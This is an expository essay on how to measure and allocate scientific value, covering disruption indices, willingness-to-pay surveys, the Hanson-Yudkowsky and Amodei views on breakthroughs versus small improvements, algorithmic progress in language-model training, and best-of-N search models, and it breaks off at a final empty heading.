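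Part of the fall may come from errors in the data. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst and colleagues, 2024) blames these errors for the decline. A paper whose reference list is missing from the database gets a D of 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because the database lists no references that later papers could also cite. Li and colleagues excluded papers with no recorded references, but incomplete lists can still inflate D.

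Reference lists have also grown longer, which gives later authors more chances to cite one of a paper's sources. In a sample of 12.8 million papers, the share of displacing papers fell only from 25% to 21% when Li and colleagues held team size, number of references and number of citations constant. The sample excludes papers with fewer than ten citations, so the two declines are not directly comparable, but changes in how scientists write and cite clearly explain much of the larger one.

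Chu and Evans's estimates are consistent with the steady count of big displacements. Papers in the top 5% of all papers by D made up an estimated 8.8% of new papers in fields with 1,000 papers a year, 3.6% at 10,000 and 0.6% at 100,000. This implies about 88, 360 and 600 such papers a year, so a field that publishes 100 times as many papers gets only about seven times as many in the top 5%.

A high D seems to identify work that experts consider disruptive. In *Innovation by Displacement* (2025), Li, Lin and Wu used a survey in which 20 scientists nominated 190 papers as either disruptive or consolidating. Given one paper of each kind, D would rank the disruptive one higher 83% of the time. Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation, which cited only mainstream logic and mathematics, scores 0.71 on D and well below zero on atypicality.

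However, the scientists had nominated papers for departing from earlier work, which is only one way to be valuable. The 2001 draft of the human genome has a D of −0.005, and the first laboratory observation of a Bose-Einstein condensate, which won a Nobel Prize, has one of −0.017. Both confirmed or extended earlier ideas, so later authors kept citing the earlier papers too.

The evidence on atypicality is weaker. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) reviews a study of 17.9 million papers in which atypical combinations tended to attract more citations. It also reviews a study of 230,000 physics papers in which atypical combinations had no strong link to recognized breakthroughs such as Nobel-winning work.

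Atypical papers also tend to have a lower D. Li and colleagues attribute this to a real conflict between combining ideas and replacing them. Across 2,461 works that appeared in two versions, D fell as the references became more unusual. But authors often add references when they revise, and a longer reference list lowers D by itself, so this comparison can't show whether the conflict is real.

### What researchers would give up for time and money

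In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) infer how productive researchers are from what those researchers would pay for more research funding or time, without counting output.

The simplest version of the idea has one input. Suppose each extra unit of input lets a researcher produce α more units of knowledge, and each unit of knowledge is worth p to the researcher in prestige or promotion. The researcher should then pay up to α × p for one more unit of input, so

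α = willingness to pay / p

If p is the same for two researchers and one would pay three times as much, that researcher must expect to be three times as productive. The full model has two inputs, a budget B and research time R:

output = α × B^γ × R^(1 − γ)

Here γ is the relative importance of money, which is high in chemistry and engineering and low in the social sciences.

The data come from a survey of professors at about 150 American institutions. They considered four hypothetical offers from their employer, each covering five years: $250,000 more in guaranteed funding, $1 million more in guaranteed funding, no administrative duties, and 20 more hours of them a month. For each offer, they named the lowest salary at which they would accept. The median researcher would give up 10 cents of salary for a dollar of research funding, and $68 to avoid an hour of administration.

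Within major fields, researchers at the 90th percentile believed they were about 52 times as productive as those at the 10th. After adjustments for narrower fields and other differences between researchers, the ratio was about 29. Among manufacturing firms, the ratio is usually between 1.5 and 5. The top of the distribution looked like a Pareto tail with an index of 2 to 3, which is far less concentrated than the financial returns on inventions. Some of that difference is expected, because researchers' beliefs, like share prices, are formed before outcomes are known.

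Bertolotti and colleagues then calculated that scientific output would rise by 130–160% if funding and duties went to the people who could make the best use of them, with the total funding of each major field unchanged. The gain comes largely from giving the most productive researchers more time for research. The reallocation would also make research budgets less unequal.

They estimate that achieving the same gain without reallocation would take about 40% more funding. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because in this model 40% more funding raises output by less than 40% unless researchers also spend much more time on research.

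Bertolotti and colleagues regard their results as plausible upper bounds. The offers were hypothetical, and overconfident researchers would look more productive than they are. Researchers with higher estimated productivity did also have more publications and citations, which is some reassurance. But in their model, society's gain from a researcher's output is always the same multiple of the researcher's own gain, so the model leaves out one of the main reasons some problems matter more than others.

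### Judging a problem before anyone has solved it

Someone directing an automated researcher has to choose problems before there are results to measure. Citations come too late for that, and so does the disruption index, which can take ten years or more to settle. One can calculate atypicality as soon as a paper has a reference list, and could even do so for a research plan. But atypicality measures what goes into the work, and its link to breakthroughs is weak.

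Willingness to pay is the only forward-looking measure of these, but Bertolotti and colleagues used it to value researchers, not problems. To value a problem, economists could ask the people who would use the answer what they would give up to have it. Such a survey would face the same difficulties with hypothetical offers, and users may not foresee what an answer would make possible.

The breakthroughs that Li, Lin and Wu's experts named most often each displaced an earlier work on the same topic, so for some problems the number of people who rely on the current solution is a cruder guide to what a better one would be worth. Marion Bradford's 1976 paper on measuring protein is still among the most cited in molecular biology, and anyone can count the laboratories that use the method before inventing a replacement. That count doesn't show whether a better method is possible, and it can't be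 made for a problem that has no solution yet.

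## Few breakthroughs or many small improvements

Researchers disagree about whether fields advance more through rare breakthroughs or through many small improvements. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) argue in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that most scientific progress comes from incremental work, and that AI agents can already do much of that work in theoretical fields. If so, AI can speed up most of the progress in those fields. But if a few discoveries account for most of the value, thousands of extra minor results add little unless they make those discoveries more likely.

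### Hanson, Yudkowsky and lumpiness

The economist Robin Hanson calls progress lumpy if it arrives in a few large advances rather than many small ones. He thinks lumpy progress is rare. In his reading of the research on innovation, most of the value comes from many small innovations, and computer science and AI have followed this pattern so far. He counts nuclear weapons and the origin of humans as exceptions.

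One argument for many small improvements is that innovation is so steady. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, Hanson argues that the overall rate of innovation looks smooth because it is the sum of many small, fairly independent advances, so even the rare big ones barely change the total. This steadiness is good evidence against extreme concentration. If each year's progress were a sum of independent advances with a tail index of 0.7, the largest advance would typically supply about a third of the year's total, and growth would vary sharply from year to year. But slow adoption also smooths growth, because an invention that takes 30 years to spread adds only a little in any one year, however valuable it is.

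Hanson does think that meta-innovation, meaning improvements in how people try new things and spread the better ones, is very lumpy. Its pace has been negligible through most of history, apart from at least four large jumps. On his view, therefore, an AI system that changed how people do research could be a large lump, even if most of the results it produced were small.

Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued about lumpiness since 2008, in what became known as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. They wanted to know whether one AI project could suddenly pull far ahead of the others, which is more likely if AI progress is lumpy.

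In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) cited AlphaGo Zero, a Go program built by Google DeepMind, as evidence that a better design can make a huge stock of small insights obsolete, and that a single laboratory can get ahead of a whole market of specialised suppliers. The program used none of the knowledge of Go that people had accumulated over centuries. It learned by playing against itself, reached a superhuman level in three days, and became the strongest version of AlphaGo. It was also simpler than its predecessor, with one neural network in place of two. Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system that suits self-play, and that AlphaGo is not a general AI.

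*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of the two men's forecasts, also credits Yudkowsky for dismissing Cyc, a long-running project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. The most advanced AI systems now need nothing from Cyc.

Hanson replied that one big earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes are distributed, and that the same goes for one big advance in AI. Two in a row would be stronger evidence. His argument holds unless the single advance is very large. Suppose a field has produced 1,000 advances, each worth at least 1 unit. With a tail index of 3, there is a 63% chance that at least one is worth more than 10 units. With an index of 0.7 it is practically certain, so finding one such advance is only weak evidence for the lower index. An advance worth more than 100 units would be much stronger evidence, because the chance of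 finding one with an index of 3 is only 0.1%.

AlphaGo Zero is hard to place on such a scale. In a later discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Paul Christiano said Yudkowsky still seemed to overestimate how big a jump AlphaGo was, and asked whether neural networks had made a noticeable jump in the quality of chess programs over time. Playing strength is also different from research value. Few people need a superhuman Go player, so most of AlphaGo Zero's value depends on what else its methods can do.

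### Amodei on discoveries in biology

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, holds a view of biology nearly opposite to Hanson's view of innovation. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he writes that "a truly tiny number of discoveries", perhaps one a year, together arguably drive more than 50% of progress in biology. Most of his examples are techniques for measuring living things or intervening in them precisely, such as genome sequencing, the gene-editing method CRISPR, and optogenetics, which makes neurons fire in response to light. He writes that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from these discoveries.

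Amodei also guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent. He notes that a few researchers make them, often repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. And since many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, researchers could pursue them in parallel. Amodei doubts that a hundredfold increase is possible, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time.

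The 50% figure is a guess based on examples, not measurement, but we can calculate how concentrated value would have to be for it to hold. Suppose biologists produced 100,000 results a year for 50 years, and the best 50 held half of the total value. If value followed a Pareto distribution, the tail index would have to be about 0.9. That is much lower than any estimate for citations, but it is within the range of 0.6 to 1 that Silverberg and Verspagen found for the financial returns on inventions, so the claim isn't outlandish.

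How concentrated the value appears depends on what counts as one discovery. Amodei's list includes "various kinds of microscopy", which covers several inventions and many refinements. It also includes genome sequencing, whose cost has fallen by several orders of magnitude over a couple of decades. Someone who counted each refinement separately would find far less concentration.

### How the same data support both views

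At a tail index of 3, the top 10% of results hold 22% of the value, and the best ten of 10,000 results would hold less than 1%. At an index of 0.7, the best ten would typically hold about 70%. Hanson's view fits an index of 3, and Amodei's fits 0.7. Estimates for inventions include both values, depending on whether one measures citations or money.

People could describe the same distribution of value as extreme concentration or as progress through a very large number of advances. In the German survey of patent owners, the top 10% of patents held 88% of the value. If the same were true of a million patents, 100,000 inventions would hold 88% of the value.

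Progress can also be smooth when value is concentrated. Among a million results whose value has a tail index of 1.5, the top 1% hold 22% of the value, but the best single result typically holds only about 0.3%, too little to show in a graph of the whole field. Hanson is mostly concerned with whether one advance can noticeably raise the total, and Amodei with how much a short list of advances contributes. Both could be right about the same field if the list were long enough.

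### Whether citations can settle the dispute

Hanson proposed testing whether machine learning is lumpier than other fields by comparing how unequally citations are distributed, since bigger advances should attract more citations. He expected little difference, because citations follow nearly the same curve in most fields once they are divided by the field's average. Dividing by the average rescales the distribution without changing how unequal it is, so the test still works.

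Hanson himself objected that the test could mislead, because citations might depend only on an advance's rank within its field. Suppose two fields have 1,000 results each, with a tail index of 3 in the first and 0.7 in the second. The best result is typically worth about 10 times as much as the least valuable one in the first field, and about 19,000 times as much in the second. If the best paper in each field gets 500 citations, the second-best 400, and so on down the ranking, the two citation curves will be identical. Hanson thought citations were unlikely to work this way, and wanted clear evidence that lumpiness varies greatly between fields. He suggested checking whether the spread of patent values differs by topic.

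The patent data don't show clearly how much lumpiness varies between fields. Vigil and Zhang calculated that value was much more concentrated in electronics than in pharmaceuticals according to French renewal records, but only slightly more according to American share prices.

Citations greatly compress differences in value, at least for patents, but Hanson's test could still work despite that compression. If tenfold value always brought 1.7 times the citations, a field with an index of 0.7 for value would have an index of about 3 for citations, and a field with 1.4 would have about 6. The lumpier field, with the lower index, would still stand out. But if citations depended only on rank within a field, the difference would disappear, so finding no difference between fields wouldn't show that they are equally lumpy.

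Finding that citations are unusually concentrated in machine learning would be ambiguous too. Chu and Evans found that the most-cited papers get a larger share of citations in larger fields, and machine learning has grown very fast, so the concentration could come from the field's size alone. Citations therefore can't settle the dispute either way without a separate measure of what the papers are worth.

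### Rayon and railroads

Economists have also tried to split up the gains from particular technologies. Hollander (1965) did this for rayon in *The Sources of Increased Efficiency*. DuPont gave him free access to thirty years of detailed cost records from several of its rayon plants. He estimated the effects of technical change and economies of scale separately, and found that technical change accounted for a very high proportion of the increase in productivity.

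This shows how much a product's makers can gain after its invention. It doesn't by itself show that the gains came from small steps, because technical change includes both new kinds of machines and many small adjustments to old ones. Cost records from rayon plants also can't measure the value of inventing rayon, because every rayon plant depends on that invention.

In a 1964 study, Robert Fogel tried to measure the value of a whole technology, the American railroads, which many historians had considered indispensable to the country's growth. He estimated their social saving for 1890, which is the extra cost of moving the same goods by the next best means, such as canals and wagons. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad Redux*, he arrived at no more than 5% of gross national product. A famous invention can have a small social saving if its substitutes are nearly as good.

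Rotemberg argues in *Railroads and the Rise of American Manufacturing* that this method can miss much of the effect on growth, because it holds the quantity of goods fixed, whereas cheap transport led manufacturers to produce more. In *Growth Off the Rails*, Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) used census data to compare manufacturing in counties that gained more or less access to markets as the network grew. They also allowed for distortions that keep firms from using as much labour or material as they profitably could. If an extra dollar of materials would yield $1.50 of output but a factory isn't buying it, a railroad that leads the factory to expand and buy it creates a gain of 50 cents on top of any saving in freight.

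With these gains included, the loss from not having the expanded rail network in 1890 would have been about 25% of gross domestic product, according to a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute. The railroads captured only 8% of the social return on their capital. The 25% estimate is at least five times Fogel's for the same technology and year, mainly because it includes how the rest of the economy responds. Neither estimate separates the effect of the first railroads from the effect of decades of improvements to them.

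### Language-model training

Software allows a more direct test, because researchers can rebuild an old method and run it beside a new one. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used over 200 published evaluations to estimate how fast training methods improved between 2012 and 2023. The compute (the number of arithmetic operations) needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the implied total gain at about 22,000-fold and investigates which innovations produced it.

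They measured each innovation by its compute-equivalent gain:

gain = compute the old method needs / compute the new method needs

Gundlach and colleagues compared how much compute different training methods need to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They started with a small modern Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one. Going back to an older way of encoding word positions multiplied the compute needed by 1.44. An older optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network during training, multiplied it by 1.67. Moving a normalization step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, multiplied it by 1.87. Different schedules for the learning rate changed it by less than 5%.

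All the tested changes together gave less than a tenfold gain at this scale, even including the switch to the Transformer from the older LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. Gundlach and colleagues then trained both types of network at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−a)

Here C is compute, 1.9 is the loss that no amount of training can remove, and A and a are constants for each type of network. The exponent a was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To halve its removable loss, a Transformer needs about 1,700 times as much compute and an LSTM about 31,000 times, so the Transformer's advantage grows as the loss falls, from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. The smaller changes to the Transformer since 2017 had almost no effect on the exponent.

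The other change whose gain depends on scale is in how developers divide compute between a larger network and more training text. Kaplan scaling, an influential formula from 2020, favoured larger networks. Chinchilla scaling, which replaced it in 2022, increases network size and training text equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this change rather than measuring it in experiments. They also assumed that developers had followed each formula in turn, which is uncertain.

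Extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023, the gains were as follows.

| Change | Gain | Share of log gains |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gains, measured on a logarithmic scale. Because the gains multiply, this scale counts a rise from 1 to 10 the same as one from 100 to 1,000.

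The total is much less certain than the table suggests, because the budgets of 2023 were tens of thousands of times larger than the largest experiments. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, though the two large changes always accounted for most of the log gains. The reconstruction also falls short of 22,000-fold by a factor of 6.5. Many small innovations that nobody tested could be part of that gap, as could better training data. If small innovations explained the whole gap, the share of the two large changes would fall to about 72%. The study stops in 2023, before reasoning models, and covers only the initial training on text.

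Combining the changes also gave less than their separate effects implied. Multiplying the individual gains predicts a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a modern Transformer may depend on each other, as the parts of a car do. A Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than in the original Model T because the other parts don't suit it, which would make the modern engine look more important than it was. For example, suppose two components double efficiency together but do nothing separately. Removing either one halves efficiency, so each appears to double it, and multiplying the two effects gives a fourfold gain when the real gain is twofold.

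Whether progress seems to come from a few breakthroughs also depends on the scale at which it is measured. At 10^16 operations, a tiny amount of compute today, the total gain since 2012 may be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware gain that Moore's law would give in ten years. Developers with little compute have therefore gained far less from the same inventions than those with more. A researcher who can run only small experiments may also mistake a breakthrough for a modest improvement, because the breakthrough's advantage appears mainly at larger scales.

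The choice of baseline can make methods appear to improve when they haven't changed. Suppose developers keep training the same kind of Transformer, with an addition called mixture of experts, using ever more compute. Compared with an LSTM, their methods appear to improve by about 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. Compared with a Transformer without the addition, the gain stays at twofold, so the rate of improvement is zero.

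### Dividing credit between a breakthrough and its improvements

The 88% depends on counting in logarithms. If one counts money saved instead, the credit each change gets depends on which came first. Suppose reaching some level of performance cost $3,360 with the methods of 2012. If the Transformer came first, it would cut the cost to under $10 and get nearly all the credit. If the smaller changes came first, their 2.6-fold gain would save about $2,070, leaving less than $1,300 for everything else to save.

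Utterback's *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries* describes how new products tend to start out crude, expensive and unreliable, then become cheaper and better through mostly incremental changes. Utterback's *Radical Innovation* (1993) quotes examples of this improvement from Ralph Gomory and Roland Schmitt. Computer memory went from one bit per chip to a million in 20 years, and incandescent bulbs became fifteen times as efficient as Edison's.

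Suppose a bulb's value is proportional to its efficiency, so that Edison's is worth 1 unit and the later one 15. If each contribution is credited with the value it added when it arrived, Edison gets 7% of the credit and the improvements get 93%. But the improvements required a bulb to improve, so one could also say that all 15 units depend on Edison. Since 14 of those units also depend on the improvements, crediting each contribution with all the value that depends on it gives 29 units of credit for 15 units of value.

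The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this double counting by averaging what each contribution adds over every possible order. Edison's bulb adds 1 unit if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so it gets 8, and the improvements get 7. This is one convention for sharing credit fairly, and others are just as consistent. The calculation also assumes that nobody else would have invented the bulb. If someone else would have invented it a year later, Edison's contribution falls to roughly the value of a year's use, much as the railroads' contribution fell when Fogel took canals into account.

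CRISPR, Amodei's best example, raises the same difficulty. Since its invention, researchers have made it more accurate, reduced unwanted edits and learned to target particular types of cell, and Amodei writes that safe use in humans needs all of these improvements. A CRISPR cure therefore depends on both the breakthrough and the refinements, and no experiment can determine how much of the credit belongs to each. Earlier work deserves credit too, because important breakthroughs usually depend on exploratory work whose importance wasn't obvious, as Roots of Progress notes in *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”*.

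A commenter on Hanson's post argued similarly that the first nuclear bomb came from many small improvements. Individually, they added nothing to the largest possible explosion, but together they took it from zero to 22 kilotons. Hanson counts nuclear weapons as a large lump, but someone counting the work behind them would find many small advances.

A funder choosing the next project only needs to estimate how much one more result would add to what people already have, without dividing the credit for past projects. Whichever kind of research produced most of the value so far, small improvements may add more soon after a breakthrough, when the new technology is still crude, and the search for a replacement may add more once the easy improvements run out.

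## What more attempts buy when ideas differ in value

If AI lets a field try ten times as many ideas, and every result is useful on its own, the field gets roughly ten times the value. Often, though, people use only the best idea. For example, doctors prescribe the best drug they have for a disease, so the nine next-best drugs add little. The gain from extra attempts then depends on how much better the best idea gets, which depends on the tail of the distribution of idea value.

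### The best of N attempts

Suppose each attempt produces an idea of random value, independent of the others, and people can recognise the best one. Let P(x) be the chance that a single idea is worth more than x. After N attempts, the expected number of ideas worth more than x is N × P(x). The best idea is typically close to the value at which this number is one:

N × P(x) = 1

For a Pareto distribution, P(x) is (x / m)^(−α). Substituting this and solving for x gives

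typical best = m × N^(1/α)

Ten times as many attempts therefore multiply the typical best by 10^(1/α), which is about 2.2 at α = 3 and about 27 at α = 0.7. An exponential distribution has a much thinner tail. If the average value is s, then P(x) is e^(−x/s), and

typical best = s × ln N

Here, making ten times as many attempts adds 2.3 times the average value, whether N rises from 10 to 100 or from 1 million to 10 million.

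With a lognormal distribution, the proportional gain from multiplying attempts shrinks as attempts accumulate. For a lognormal with a mean ten times its median, which roughly fits the survey of European patents, the typical value of the best attempt rises about 9-fold when attempts go from 10 to 100, 3.9-fold from 1,000 to 10,000, and 2.6-fold from 1 million to 10 million. If research value is lognormal, multiplying attempts therefore brings the smallest proportional gain in areas where people have already tried the most.

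| Distribution of value | Best of 10,000 compared with best of 1,000 | Attempts needed to double the best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 0.7 | 27 times | about 1,600 |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 4.6 times | about 2,800 |
| Lognormal, mean ten times the median | 3.9 times | about 3,100 |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 2.2 times | 8,000 |
| Exponential | 1.3 times | 1,000,000 |

When α is below 1, it hardly matters whether people use every result or only the best. The few largest results dominate the total, so at α = 0.7 the total also typically rises about 27-fold.

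These are typical values, and luck can matter more than effort. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Charles Jones (2022) proved that for any continuous distribution, N × P(best) follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 when N is large. It follows that, among laboratories that make the same number of attempts, one at the 90th percentile of luck has a best idea worth 2.8 times that of one at the 10th if α = 3, and about 82 times if α = 0.7. A laboratory that makes ten times as many attempts as its rival has a 10 in 11 chance of finding the better idea whatever the distribution, and the tail affects only how much better that idea is likely to be.

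For some problems, such as proving a particular theorem, any successful attempt is worth about the same, so more attempts only raise the chance of success. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6% with ten attempts, 63% with 100, and nearly 100% with 1,000. Making ten times as many attempts adds a lot of value on hard problems and almost none on problems that people would have solved anyway.

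### Steady growth from a growing number of attempts

Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, used a model of this kind to explain why patenting had stayed roughly constant and productivity growth had not risen over forty years, even though research employment had risen sharply. In the model, researchers draw new techniques for producing each good, and a technique earns a patent only if it beats the best one so far.

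Each of the first N techniques is equally likely to be the best, whatever the distribution of their values, so the chance that the latest one sets a record is 1/N. If researchers have made 1,000 attempts at improving a product and make 40 more this year, they can expect about 0.04 new records. With 2,000 past attempts, they need about 80 new ones to expect the same. A constant flow of new records, and so of patents, therefore requires ever more research.

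The distribution matters for the size of each record. With a Pareto distribution, a record beats the previous best by the same percentage on average, however good the previous best was. The teaching note *Innovation as a search process* gives the average improvement as 1/(α − 1), or 50% at α = 3. In an earlier version of the paper, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), Kortum proved that only the Pareto has this property. Set the lowest possible value to 1. The chance that a record beats the old best x by a factor of at least y is P(xy) / P(x). If this is the same for every x, then

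P(xy) = P(x) × P(y)

and the only distributions that satisfy this are those with P(x) = x^(−α). Steady records of a steady percentage size then give steady growth:

productivity growth = growth of the research stock / α

The research stock is the total of all past attempts. If it grows 4% a year and α is 3, productivity grows about 1.3% a year. If the number of researchers stops growing, the stock still rises, but by a smaller percentage each year. After 50 years of constant effort, another year adds 2% to the stock and about 0.7% to productivity. After 100 years, both percentages are half as large.

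If AI permanently multiplied the number of attempts per year by ten, then by the same formula, with 4% growth in research and α = 3, productivity growth would jump from 1.3% to about 13%. It would then gradually fall back to 1.3% as the stock of attempts caught up. Productivity would be about 1.6 times its level without AI after ten years, and would never exceed 2.2 times that level.

This pessimistic result depends on researchers always drawing from the same distribution, so that past discoveries don't improve new ideas. *Innovation as a search process* also considers the opposite case, in which the worst idea researchers might try improves in step with the best technique in use. A constant number of researchers can then sustain constant growth, and ten times as many attempts make growth permanently ten times as fast. Whether AI brings a one-time gain or lasting acceleration therefore depends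 more on how discoveries help later research than on the exact value of α.

### Growth from combinations of ideas

Jones found that steady growth is also possible without a Pareto tail. New ideas often combine old ones, as Gutenberg's printing press combined movable type, paper, ink and a wine press. If a recipe can include or leave out each of k ingredients, there are 2^k possible recipes. Twenty ingredients give about a million recipes, and forty give about a trillion.

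Suppose the value of recipes follows an exponential distribution and researchers evaluate all of them. The typical best is then

s × ln(2^k) = 0.69 × s × k

so it rises in proportion to the number of ingredients. If that number grows 2% a year, so does the value of the best recipe. The number of recipes grows so quickly that it makes up for the thin tail.

Jones's model gives steady growth only if the distribution of idea values has a tail that is thin, but not too thin. The normal, exponential and gamma distributions all meet this condition. With a lognormal distribution, growth keeps accelerating, and with a Pareto distribution it explodes. A tail thinner than all of these, such as that of the Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for life expectancy, gives only a fixed gain each year. Jones therefore removes the need for a Pareto distribution but still requires a particular class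 of tails, which includes those of many familiar distributions.

The two models make different predictions about the number of improvements. In Kortum's model, a constant flow of large improvements sustains growth, while in Jones's, each new best idea is only slightly better than the last, so steady growth requires more and more of them. American inventors received about 40,000 US patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits Kortum's model. But they received 186,000 in 2019, and the total including foreign inventors was 390,000. Jones calculates that, under Kortum's assumptions, the rise in patents would mean that growth had become eight times as fast, which didn't happen.

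Changes in patent law after 1980 may explain part of that rise. Jones therefore also counts breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Their number rose about fourfold between 1900 and 1980, before the legal changes, and more than twentyfold over the whole century. But Li, Lin and Wu found that the number of highly displacing papers stayed about the same from 1965 to 2020, which fits Kortum's prediction better. Which model looks right depends largely on what is counted as an important idea.

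### Ever more researchers for the same rate of progress

In both models, steady progress takes a growing number of researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested whether this has been true in practice. They define research productivity as the growth rate of output divided by the number of researchers:

research productivity = growth rate / number of researchers

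The best example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Sustaining that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

In the study's 2017 version, Bloom and colleagues estimated that research effort in the United States had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. They measured effort as spending on research and other intellectual products, divided by the wages of highly educated workers. Most of the fall in research productivity reflects the rise in effort, since productivity growth itself slowed by less than half. They found that research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and at similar rates for treatments of cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85% of the firms they studied, by about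 10% a year on average.

These declines depend on measuring progress in percentages. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* doubted that percentage growth was the right benchmark. Over forty years, Moore's law multiplied the number of transistors on a chip about a million-fold. The number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each one adds more than 50,000 times as many transistors per year as before. Agrawal and colleagues likewise point out in *AI in Science* that new ideas per scientist can rise even while research productivity, measured in percentages, falls.

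The evidence is consistent with Kortum's model, but it doesn't show how steep the tail is. In that model, α equals the growth rate of research divided by the growth rate of output. Research on chips grew about 7% a year and chip density about 35%, which would imply an α of only 0.2. More plausibly, each generation of chips gave engineers a better starting point for the next, which violates the model's assumption of a fixed distribution.

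Estimates for industry as a whole suggest the opposite. Kortum cites econometric estimates that imply an α above 10, which means ten times as many attempts would improve the best technique by at most 26%. The tail indices for the money inventions earn are far lower, at 0.6 to 1. But a technique that is 5% better than its rivals can win an entire market, so we can't use an index estimated from profits to predict how much the best technique would improve with more attempts.

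### Choosing what to test

So far we have assumed that people can tell which idea is best. If they can't rank the candidates at all, they have to choose one at random, and its expected value is the average whether they have ten candidates or ten million.

Imperfect rankings also lose much of the benefit when values are very uneven. Suppose value follows the lognormal distribution in the table above. With a perfect ranking, the best of 1,000 ideas is typically worth about 760 times the median idea. If people instead choose by a score that has a correlation of 0.5 with the logarithm of value, their top choice is typically worth about 28 times the median, the square root of 760. Having ten times as many ideas would roughly double the value of that choice, while ranking the original 1,000 perfectly would multiply it by about 27.

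AI can help by improving the ranking. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) models a firm looking for, for example, a drug that binds to a particular protein. A predictive model, which could be a scientist's intuition or an AI system, gives each candidate a probability of success. The firm tests candidates from most to least likely to succeed. It stops when one succeeds, or when the next candidate's chance of success, multiplied by the value of a success, is less than the cost of a test.

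Suppose a success is worth $100 million, a test costs $8 million, and the five best candidates have chances of 30%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 2%. A firm would test up to the first three, stopping if one succeeds. It has a 49.6% chance of success, makes 2.26 tests on average, and earns an expected profit of about $31.5 million. A better predictive model might change the chances to 60%, 4%, 1%, 1% and 1%. The firm would then test only the first candidate, with a 60% chance of success and an expected profit of $52 million.

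Better prediction can also lead to fewer discoveries. If the new chances are 45%, 7.5%, 7.5%, 5% and 2%, the firm again tests only the first candidate, because testing the second is no longer worth the $8 million cost. Its expected profit rises to $37 million, but its chance of finding a drug falls to 45%. Society could be worse off if the drug is worth much more to patients than to the firm. In other cases, better prediction leads to more tests. If every candidate had a 5% chance, the firm would test none, but it would start testing if AI identified a few with a 20% chance.

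When successes differ in value, the firm should often test the riskier candidate first. Suppose one candidate has a 10% chance of being worth $10 million, another has a 50% chance of being worth $2 million, and each test costs $500,000. Both have an expected value of $1 million before testing costs. If the firm starts with the riskier candidate and it succeeds, the firm doesn't need to test the other. If it fails, the firm can still test the other. This order gives an expected profit of $950,000, compared with $900,000 for the reverse. A good ranking should therefore reflect both how valuable a success would be and how likely it is.

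In *AI in Science*, Agrawal and colleagues describe a simpler case, in which exactly one molecule in a set of a million works. A chemist testing at random needs about 500,000 tests on average to find it. With an AI system whose suggestions each have a 1% chance of being right, the chemist needs about 100. Better selection then helps as much as running 5,000 times as many tests.

This is one reason Agrawal and colleagues prefer their model to Jones's, in which researchers must evaluate every possible recipe. Jones replies that researchers may be able to dismiss bad recipes, such as the economist George Akerlof's "chicken ice cream", almost instantly. Chess grandmasters similarly ignore most possible moves. But this reply depends on people already being able to rank ideas with little effort, which is easier for ice cream than for proteins or whole research proposals.

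Even with a good ranking, the firm has to test the ideas. Running all the tests at once saves time, but the firm can't cancel the rest when one succeeds, so in the first example it would pay for three tests every time instead of 2.26 on average. Agrawal and colleagues find that running tests one after another becomes more attractive when tests are faster, and warn that much of the benefit of AI may be lost without investment in testing capacity.

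### When similar questions have similar answers

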